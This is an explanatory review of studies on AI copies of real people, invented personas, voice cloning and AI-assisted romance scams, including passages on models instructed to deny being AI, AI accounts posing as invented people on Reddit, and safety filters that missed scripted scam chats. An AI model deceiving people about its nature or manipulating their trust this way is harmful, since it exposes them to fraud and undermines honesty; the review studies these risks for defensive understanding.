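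Asking "Are you AI?" didn't expose the copies, because they stayed in character. Asking where the person was, or about a recent event such as the Super Bowl halftime show, reliably did. A copy with web search could now answer the halftime show question, but it still wouldn't have the person's location.

### Friends and strangers as judges

The judges in both of those experiments knew the person being copied. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed the same answers to friends and to strangers. A volunteer supplied about ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions. Five versions of a copy, all built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same questions. Judges then ranked the six answers by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least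 three years, and five were strangers who had seen only a basic profile.

The friends ranked the real person's answer first more often than any copy's. The strangers significantly preferred one copy to the real person. That copy, their favourite, had a memory of the volunteer's messages but had not been trained on them, and the friends ranked copies of that kind lowest.

The answers to one question may show why. Asked whether big cities or small ones appealed more, the volunteer began, flatly, "Big cities." The copy with memory only also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy a small town. That probably sounds like a thoughtful person to a stranger, but a friend knows that the volunteer doesn't talk like that.

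With only twelve judges ranking single replies, the exact rates don't mean much. But the difference between the two groups is large, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a copy, because people whose trust is worth exploiting are also the most likely to notice something wrong.

In the same experiment, training on old messages mainly improved small talk, where tone and brevity count, while a memory the copy could look things up in mainly improved answers about opinions. When asked about films, a copy that had only training gave a short reply in the right tone about mysteries and science fiction, while a copy that had only memory mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, but in less personal wording. The best versions combined both methods. Adding older messages improved scores on automatic measures of similarity until the archive went back about eight years. Adding messages older than that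 lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because the volunteer had changed.

### Opinions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives a lot of information about one person and predicts that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

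The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20, so the twins' answers account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but random answers score 0.629. A model with no information about the person scores 0.734, and one with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, scores 0.746. Also giving the model hundreds of the person's other answers barely improved accuracy, but raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

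Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve while the other stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

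On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own, and they varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also had near-perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and their answers showed more trust in other people and technology than their originals' did. Twins of richer, better educated and politically moderate people were more accurate. The team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 produced the best correlation of any version, 0.23.

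Two earlier studies had more encouraging results, with twins' accuracy at 85% and 88% of the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues object that these studies relied on a narrow set of well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training. The low correlation in their own study doesn't measure how easily a twin would be caught, because a friend would hardly notice that a copy had answered 5 where the original would have answered 4.

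Daniel Dennett, who wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people, had earlier helped to test a copy of himself. The philosopher Schwitzgebel and three colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 articles (*DigiDan's "Mistake"*, 2025). They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the copy, DigiDan, each question four times. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five, and were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guess, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). The experts' errors are somewhat easier to understand because DigiDan had four chances to produce a convincing answer to each question.

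On one question, whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, 11 of the 25 experts chose DigiDan's answer that some existing robots already had them. Only 5 chose Dennett's own answer, which was that smart machines don't have beliefs and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". The experts' mistake was understandable, because for most of his career Dennett had held that even a chess computer has beliefs in the ordinary sense. He became more sceptical about AI only late in life, and most of the books DigiDan had learned from took his earlier view.

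Schwitzgebel thinks DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his style, which had more wit and sparkle than DigiDan's. The copy of Wellyanto's lead author reproduced plenty of his style but little content. This is probably because Dennett's books set out his opinions at length, while the lead author's texts to his friends mostly showed how he texts.

### Writing style

The copies in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) were based on far less material. The researchers gave six language models three product reviews by one Amazon customer and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They did this for 100 customers, chosen because their style was unusually consistent. Software then tested whether each new review was close enough to the old ones to pass as the same person's work.

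Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Gemini's score is less impressive than it looks, because it copied about 700 sentences word for word from the reviews it was meant to imitate. The customers themselves repeated only 58 sentences from one half of their reviews in the other half. In one case Gemini reproduced a complaint almost exactly but changed "the Proctor-Silex" to "the off-brand torture device". A longer instruction with style advice and a ban on copying made little difference.

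Texts by most of the other models resembled one another more than they resembled the customers' reviews. A model seems to have a style of its own that three examples don't override. The models tested were those available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better. Human readers may also be easier to fool than the software, which only compares styles. But a casual impostor would probably start with a short sample and a written instruction, and that method also worked badly in Shi's experiment, where the judges were human. Both results suggest that imitating an ordinary person's writing requires training a model on that person's messages.

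### Voices and faces

Copying a voice takes much less material. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial service to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each. Fifty listeners found it hard to tell the clones from real speakers, but the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from both. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) asked people whether two clips were of the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median participant answered yes 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips were of two different but similar speakers.

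People can also be too suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested how well 1,768 listeners could tell real speech from fake. Typical accuracy was about 67%, and 72% among those who called themselves computer experts. Fakes from commercial voice services were among the hardest to detect, but listeners did worse on real recordings than on most kinds of fake. A mother might therefore not believe her real daughter calling from a stranger's phone.

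The speakers in Lavan's study were strangers to the listeners. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Each participant then rated real and cloned samples of both voices, as did 47 strangers. People who knew the speakers rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The paper suggests that the software smooths out accents and ways of speaking, bringing them closer to what listeners generally like. Guo's written answers showed a very similar pattern, with the copy pleasing strangers more than friends. These ratings measure impressions and not detection, though, since someone can find a friend's voice slightly off without suspecting a machine.

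In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of a lecturer and played it to 17 of the lecturer's students. They then tested the voices of two online content creators on 65 of the creators' followers. Participants often recognised the creators' voices, but they mostly didn't judge the character to have the speaker's personality. The lecturer's voice made the character seem closer to the lecturer in likability and agreeableness. Neither effect appeared with the creators' voices, and only extraversion moved in the expected direction. The second study tested eight qualities without correcting for multiple comparisons, so there was roughly a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck.

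AI voices also convey emotion less well. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Mandarin speakers recognised emotions less accurately and more slowly in AI voices than in human ones.

A phone scam, however, may not need much personality or subtlety. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a caller ID that the person answering trusted. The combination was highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result doesn't really conflict with Kuch's. Many of Kuch's participants complained about the character's stiff face, which isn't a problem on the phone. A parent who thinks a child is in danger also isn't judging how agreeable the child seems.

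Research on faces is less informative about copying. Lavan and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. The AI-generated faces didn't depict anyone real, so the finding is more relevant to invented characters. The experiments didn't test whether a mother would accept a copy of her daughter's face on a video call.

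### Where copying is already cheap

The computing costs very little. Shi's training cost under $5, and each reply from the copy of Wellyanto's lead author cost 3.9 cents. Many people have posted more than four minutes of clean speech online, so voices are the easiest thing to copy, particularly for a short call or for listeners who have never met the speaker.

Private messages are harder to get, but everyone in a conversation has both sides of it. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, and critics pointed out that the other people in those conversations get no notice and can't refuse. A former partner may already have several hundred examples of someone's writing, about as many as in Shi's smallest training set.

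They would be examples of how that person writes to a partner, though. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early version of their copy that used only WhatsApp messages to family was polite and reserved. Another, which used only messages from the dating app Tinder, was aggressively flirtatious and would not have convinced his family for long.

### What is hardest to copy

Voice is the easiest part of a person to copy, and shared history is probably the hardest. Style and opinions fall in between, depending on what the archive contains. The evidence about shared history is indirect because the experiments mostly didn't test it. Wellyanto and colleagues barred questions about it, while Guo and colleagues asked general questions and excluded close relatives as judges.

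In the Personal Imitation Game, one friend identified the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The copy saw the same exchange but missed the reference. In another game, the copy brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in New York's Metropolitan Museum, for no clear reason. The friend had to look it up and didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York.

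Shi's results seem to point the other way, since the best copy got higher ratings on personal topics than on general ones, but the real people did too. The personal topics were also things like a favourite holiday or a comforting meal, which the judge may not have been part of. If the judge wasn't on the holiday, the copy can describe any plausible one. A question about something the judge and the original did together is much harder, because the judge already knows the answer.

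Better retrieval should find more of people's written shared history, and newer models will probably stop overusing emojis, but neither will recover a conversation that nobody recorded. The participants in Sharevski's experiment saw no immediate defence except for families and friends to agree on a codeword. A codeword is a piece of shared history that people create on purpose, and it works as long as nobody puts it in a text message.

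## Experiments with invented conversation partners

An invented character has no shared history with its target to get wrong, so at first it only has to pass as human. The usual measure is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person.

### The Turing test with a persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, a judge had up to five minutes to question a person and a program on a split screen. In some games the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

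Without the persona, the same model won only 36% of its games, although Jones and Bergen still told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge. They also gave it recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid.

| Program | Persona | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
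| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Jones and Bergen had tested five sets of instructions and seven models beforehand and kept the ones that did best. The 73% therefore comes from a persona chosen for its performance, and a randomly chosen one would probably score lower.

A program can look more human than a human, according to Jones and Bergen, because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a real person can fit that idea badly. The human players also had no persona. They might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

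Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked badly, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of both. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the program's instructions, though few tried either. They were also right more often when they chose a partner because that partner didn't know something. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use had no consistent effect on how often judges were right.

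The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the same persona. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. In the five-minute games with Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 had won 76% and LLaMa 65%. LLaMa's fall is small enough to be chance. Extra time may help judges a little, but it didn't let them identify the human reliably.

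### A test in Finnish

All of those games were in English. Finnish should be harder for a language model, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail for these reasons. Thirty-six people played games lasting 30 to 100 minutes; 17 correctly picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. This is close to chance, but with so few games it is also consistent with judges who would be right two times in three.

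Colloquial Finnish helped the model. Judges tended to treat slang and sloppy grammar as signs of a person, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. A missing comma and a word like "gonna" impressed one judge. Judges who looked for memories, feelings and tastes did somewhat better but were less confident in their final answer.

To create the persona, Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the game description that human players received and asked it to write its own role instructions. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out, so an operator may no longer need much skill to create a convincing persona.

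A stranger who claims to belong to a particular group may be harder for a model to play. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Machines as judges

A persona also makes an AI harder for other language models to detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's short games. The original human judges had been right in 69% of these games when the AI had no persona and in 40% when it had one. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93% to 58%.

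GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona hardly reduced its accuracy. But it was choosing between two conversations, one of them certainly human, while someone texting a stranger has only one to judge. When GPTZero classified single conversations, its accuracy was 77%. The programs it was judging were also older than the detector, so it may do less well against current models.

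### Why the pass rates can't be subtracted

The best copy in Shi's acquaintance test had a pass rate of 44%, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's test. The 29-point gap doesn't measure how much better it is to invent someone, because the two figures are on different scales. Shi's judges saw one partner at a time, so they could have accepted everybody or nobody. Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose between a person and a machine, so 50% meant they chose each equally often.

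A rough conversion is possible. Let a be the share of single conversations in which judges accept the machine, and h the share in which they accept a real person. Suppose that a judge who sees both decides about each separately, and tosses a coin if the two verdicts are the same. Then

machine's win rate = ½ + (a − h)/2

For Shi's best copy a was 0.44, and for the real people h was 0.71, which gives a win rate of about 0.37. The figure comparable to 73% would therefore be closer to 37% than to 44%. The coin-toss assumption is crude, though, because a judge who finds both partners believable will still usually prefer one.

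That makes the gap look bigger, but the gap doesn't measure the advantage of inventing a character. Shi's best copy was a small open model, while GPT-4.5 was a large commercial one, and Shi's chats lasted three minutes instead of five. More importantly, a friend of the person being copied can reject a copy because it seems like a machine or because it doesn't seem like that person. Jones and Bergen's judges could reject a program only for the first reason. If they had been looking for a particular friend, GPT-4.5's introverted student would have failed almost every time, because he wasn't based on anyone they knew. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) similarly argues that these tests measure how human a program seems to strangers over a few minutes, and that a successful fictional character isn't a copy of anyone.

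In Wellyanto's last round, judges compared the copy directly with the author and picked the copy 35% of the time, but they were also looking for a particular friend.

A fairer comparison would have one model talk to people from the same group for the same length of time, posing as an old friend to some and a new acquaintance to others. It would measure an outcome that matters in both cases, such as how much people trusted their partner or whether they did what it asked.

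### Inside the scam compounds

One experiment has measured trust and compliance for invented characters, but it did not compare them with copies of real people. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied *romance baiting*, a fraud in which weeks of friendly or romantic chat prepare the target for a false investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims.

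The work has three stages. Workers first send many messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They then chat with the remaining targets every day for weeks or months. Once a target trusts the character, a senior worker takes over and introduces the investment.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. From this, the paper estimates that 87% of scam labour is conversation that a language model could take over. Other companies may differ, and some of these workers' tasks may be harder to automate than they look, but most of the work is clearly typing friendly messages from a script.

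One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The company chose that job because it explained her money and most men wouldn't ask about the details. In terms of the earlier worked example, inventing a life that few people know how to check can make a character more likely to pass each check.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their writing, translate it, or draft replies based on the chat so far. Nobody reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than the models. Insiders also thought the final stage was too important to leave to a machine.

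### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could do the trust-building stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI. Thirty-two people enrolled, 10 withdrew, and 22 finished.

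The AI partner posed as either a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, always of the opposite sex to the volunteer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the messages. Other software stored summaries of earlier days, delayed the replies, added small typing errors, and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. They also used similar invented identities, so the experiment compared a machine and a person who were both playing a character.

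At the end, volunteers trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about seven studies in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, but it was smaller and not statistically significant for reliability.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46%) agreed when the AI asked and about four (18%) when the human did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18%. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers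 may have had more use for the productivity app.

Attention probably explains the difference in trust. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One called their AI partner "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". The human partners were staff doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, and may have been less eager to hear about a stranger's day. Real scammers have more practice and much stronger reasons to try, so they might have done better. But they also juggle dozens of conversations at once, while a model can give every target the same attention.

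Volunteers made allowances for the AI's lapses, much as Joan's friends had made allowances for her. The AI once forgot a volunteer's name and another time introduced itself again, but people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." Some volunteers briefly suspected a machine, usually because their partner knew so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

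After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know there is something to explain. Hindsight may have played a part, but it alone wouldn't tell people which partner to choose, so the messages must have contained usable clues. The volunteers hadn't put them together because nobody had given them a reason to. In Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, judges were looking for a machine from the start but had only a few minutes of chat to go on.

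Gressel and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the study. The sample was small, and most participants were connected with one university. The chats were platonic, used only text and lasted a week, whereas real romance baiting can take months. No money was at stake, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the study did not measure how many strangers would answer a first message. The ten who withdrew gave reasons such as lack of time or interest, and a real scammer would also lose people who lost interest.

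### What the safety filters missed

Gressel and colleagues also tested existing safeguards. They gave three models the AI partner's instructions, which included denying that it was an AI. They then asked each model whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

To test content filters, researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, up to the point where a senior scammer would take over. Human experts checked a sample for realism. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's Perspective flagged about 2% of the conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19%, but all the flags were mistakes, so the filters correctly detected none of the scams. OpenAI's tool, for instance, classed a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

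This result is less surprising than it sounds, because OpenAI's and Google's tools look for abusive language. They also missed every tax scam. Llama Guard caught 98% of the tax scams, which involve threats and demands, but a character's question about whether you have eaten lunch contains neither. Each filter also judged one message at a time. A system that followed the whole conversation might detect quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of money, though if a human takes over for the last stage, the company running the model may never see that part.

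### Invented victims

The week of texting couldn't show whether an invented character can stay consistent for longer. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Victim as a Service*. They built CHATTERBOX, a system that plays potential victims to collect conversations with real scammers. It had 37 invented Americans, aged from their thirties to their seventies, who had accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and never wrote to anyone first.

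Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, and the system talked to 568 of these. Conversations that got past the opening exchanges averaged 7.8 days and 44 messages. The longest ran for 46 days and 487 messages. The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest.

Each character had a fixed record of family, job, finances, hobbies and appearance, which the model received before every reply. The record kept these facts consistent, but it didn't include the current date or time, so early versions wished people good morning in the evening and ignored gaps of several days. The team fixed this by adding the date and the character's local time to the conversation.

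In most conversations, the scammer asked a question to test whether the victim was genuine, such as "are you a real person?", and in a fifth the scammer asked for a selfie. The system already had generated pictures of each character. Some scammers used "alaye", a word Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other and avoid wasting time. The model replied that it wasn't familiar with the word, as a real victim would.

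CHATTERBOX is only moderate evidence that a model can keep up a character alone. People approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, every selfie and every move to another app, and checked later exchanges at intervals. They could edit a reply or write their own. The characters also had an easy task, since the scammers led the conversation and wrote twice as many messages as the characters did. And scammers who keep writing may not be convinced. A scammer with a quota may carry on with a doubtful prospect because sending another message takes little effort.

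Still, the project shows in practice how invented characters can be reused, which makes inventing them attractive. The 37 characters held an average of about 15 conversations each. Most of the people they talked to had professional experience with false identities, unlike ordinary targets.

### Closeness and the AI label

Romance fraud depends on hiding that the persona is invented, whereas companion apps disclose it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. For about 15 minutes, 492 German-speaking students exchanged answers with a partner of the same sex, using questions that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The students then rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different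 degrees.

Participants received answers written in advance. Six students had written one set, and PaLM 2, a Google model, had written the other in the voices of six invented students. Kleinert and colleagues matched names, ages and subjects of study across the two sets. In one part of the experiment, all participants believed they were talking to a person. When the questions were personal, such as one about their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85). With small talk, they felt closer to the real students (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance.

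Participants felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones, apparently because the invented students revealed more. Their answers contained more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words. Kleinert and colleagues point out that telling a stranger something personal is risky for a person, who may be embarrassed or hurt. An invented character has no secrets to protect, so it does not face this risk. The real students had also written their answers in a room with the people they expected to read them, which may have made them more guarded than they would have been online.

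None of the answers responded to anything the participant had written, so the invented students' appeal didn't come from adapting to the person they were talking to.

In the other part, which used only personal questions, participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close than those who believed their partner was human, at 3.72 on average compared with 4.17. But those who believed they had an AI partner still felt about a point closer at the end than they had after the introductions.

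The paper's title continues "but only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The reported averages imply that human and AI answers both scored about 3.7 when participants believed they came from an AI, so the AI's advantage disappeared in this sample. However, the label's effect on that advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). The study also used an old model, PaLM 2, and a small sample of six characters. A single session can't show whether knowing that a partner is artificial still matters after months of daily conversation.

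### Faces of people who don't exist

An invented character usually needs a photograph. The scammers who used Hunter Bigham's pictures risked somebody finding him, and a generated face removes that risk. Switching to generated faces would still be a bad choice for scammers if people trusted those faces less than real ones.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites early studies in which people judged synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones. People also often mistook the synthetic faces for real ones. One proposed reason is that the software tends to produce average-looking faces, which seem familiar.

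Those studies mostly used an older type of image generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used a newer type, called diffusion, and found that participants classified 37% of real faces as real, compared with 21% of synthetic faces. The synthetic faces also looked more distinctive rather than more average. The earlier advantage may therefore have been specific to the older type of generator, and results may change again with the next one.

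*The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* compared five sets of faces, one of them AI-generated. Average trust was about the same for every set except one of "low trust" faces, which scored lower. This suggests that a face's features affect trust more than whether it is AI-generated. Someone inventing a character can keep generating faces until one looks trustworthy, while someone copying a real person has to use that person's face.

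These ratings were of pictures alone, without any conversation. People may judge a face differently after a week of messages from the person it supposedly shows. In CHATTERBOX, the generated selfies were good enough for many conversations to continue, but the scammers who asked for them hoped to find a victim and had little reason to want the pictures to be fake.

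## Whether tailoring a character to its target adds influence

Someone who invents a character can choose its job, temperament and life story as freely as its face. Suppose a scammer, or an AI system with an aim of its own, wants to influence a retired nurse who lives alone. The manipulator could tailor the message to her, for example by mentioning her pension, or tailor the character to her by posing as a widowed nurse. Or it could do neither, and just reply quickly, remember what she said yesterday and ask how she slept, as it would with anyone.

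The success of one of these isn't evidence that the others work. Gressel's AI texting partner, for example, won people's trust with a ready-made identity, probably by being attentive, so its success doesn't show that tailoring a character to its target adds influence. Most experiments on "personalised" persuasion have tested tailoring the message rather than the character.

### Fitting the message

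The best-known large effect comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received basic facts about them, such as their age and gender. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds, but still large. For example, if 30 in 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 44 in 100 would have moved towards GPT-4.

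However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is a machine and also has personal information. Without the information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by a smaller amount that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). These two results don't show that the information made the difference, because one can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly from each other. With 820 participants spread over four conditions, the study can't estimate the effect of the information very precisely.

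Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured that effect directly with far more people. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The first added the person's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used a second model to pick the reply that looked most likely to persuade that person.

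Personalising added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.60.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they compared. Salvi's headline figure compares a personalised model with humans, while Hackenburg's compares it with the same kind of model without the personal information. Small studies also tend to produce more extreme estimates, and the striking ones get more attention. Any model in a conversation can adapt to what the person types, which may partly explain why a list of facts about them adds little. It can't be the whole explanation, because the facts also made no difference when the model had no replies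 to adapt to. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts that found this using single messages and up to ten facts about the reader.

Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A scammer who wrongly guesses that the nurse is religious might have done better to leave religion out of the message.

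*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best rather than whether it works. That seems right, because age, gender and party are crude facts about a person. Two months of chatting with a persona may reveal that someone is afraid of dying alone, and none of these experiments gave a model information that personal.

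### Facts and warmth

In experiments on opinions, information seems to matter more than charm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, a campaign technique built on sympathetic, non-judgemental conversation, worked worse than telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

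Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, again apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested more systematically what makes an AI persuasive. In experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed conspiracy theories, they changed one feature of the AI's argument at a time. It made little difference whether they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the exchange with a single tailored message. The AI's effect on beliefs shrank substantially only when it had to persuade without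 facts or reasoning. In a correlational analysis, larger changes of mind also went with factual argument rather than rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

All this counts against the idea that a likeable character is the best way to change someone's political views. It is much weaker evidence about personal requests, since statistics weren't what persuaded the widow in the AARP story to send money.

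### The Reddit experiment

A University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team ran AI accounts that replied to these posts. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

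The team randomly assigned each post to one of three AI conditions and compared the results with ordinary human comments.

| Condition | What the model had | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | Training on past comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
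| Human comments | Not applicable | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The team emphasised that AI did three to six times as well as humans, but the effect of tailoring is measured by comparing the generic and personalised conditions, which differ by only 1.2 points. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the true effect of personalising could be anywhere from about 7 points worse to about 10 points better. The result is therefore consistent with both Hackenburg's small effect and a much larger one.

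The accounts also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release. About 43% claimed some personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, but only 4% cited formal credentials. Made-up experiences are perhaps safer to claim than made-up credentials because readers have more difficulty checking them.

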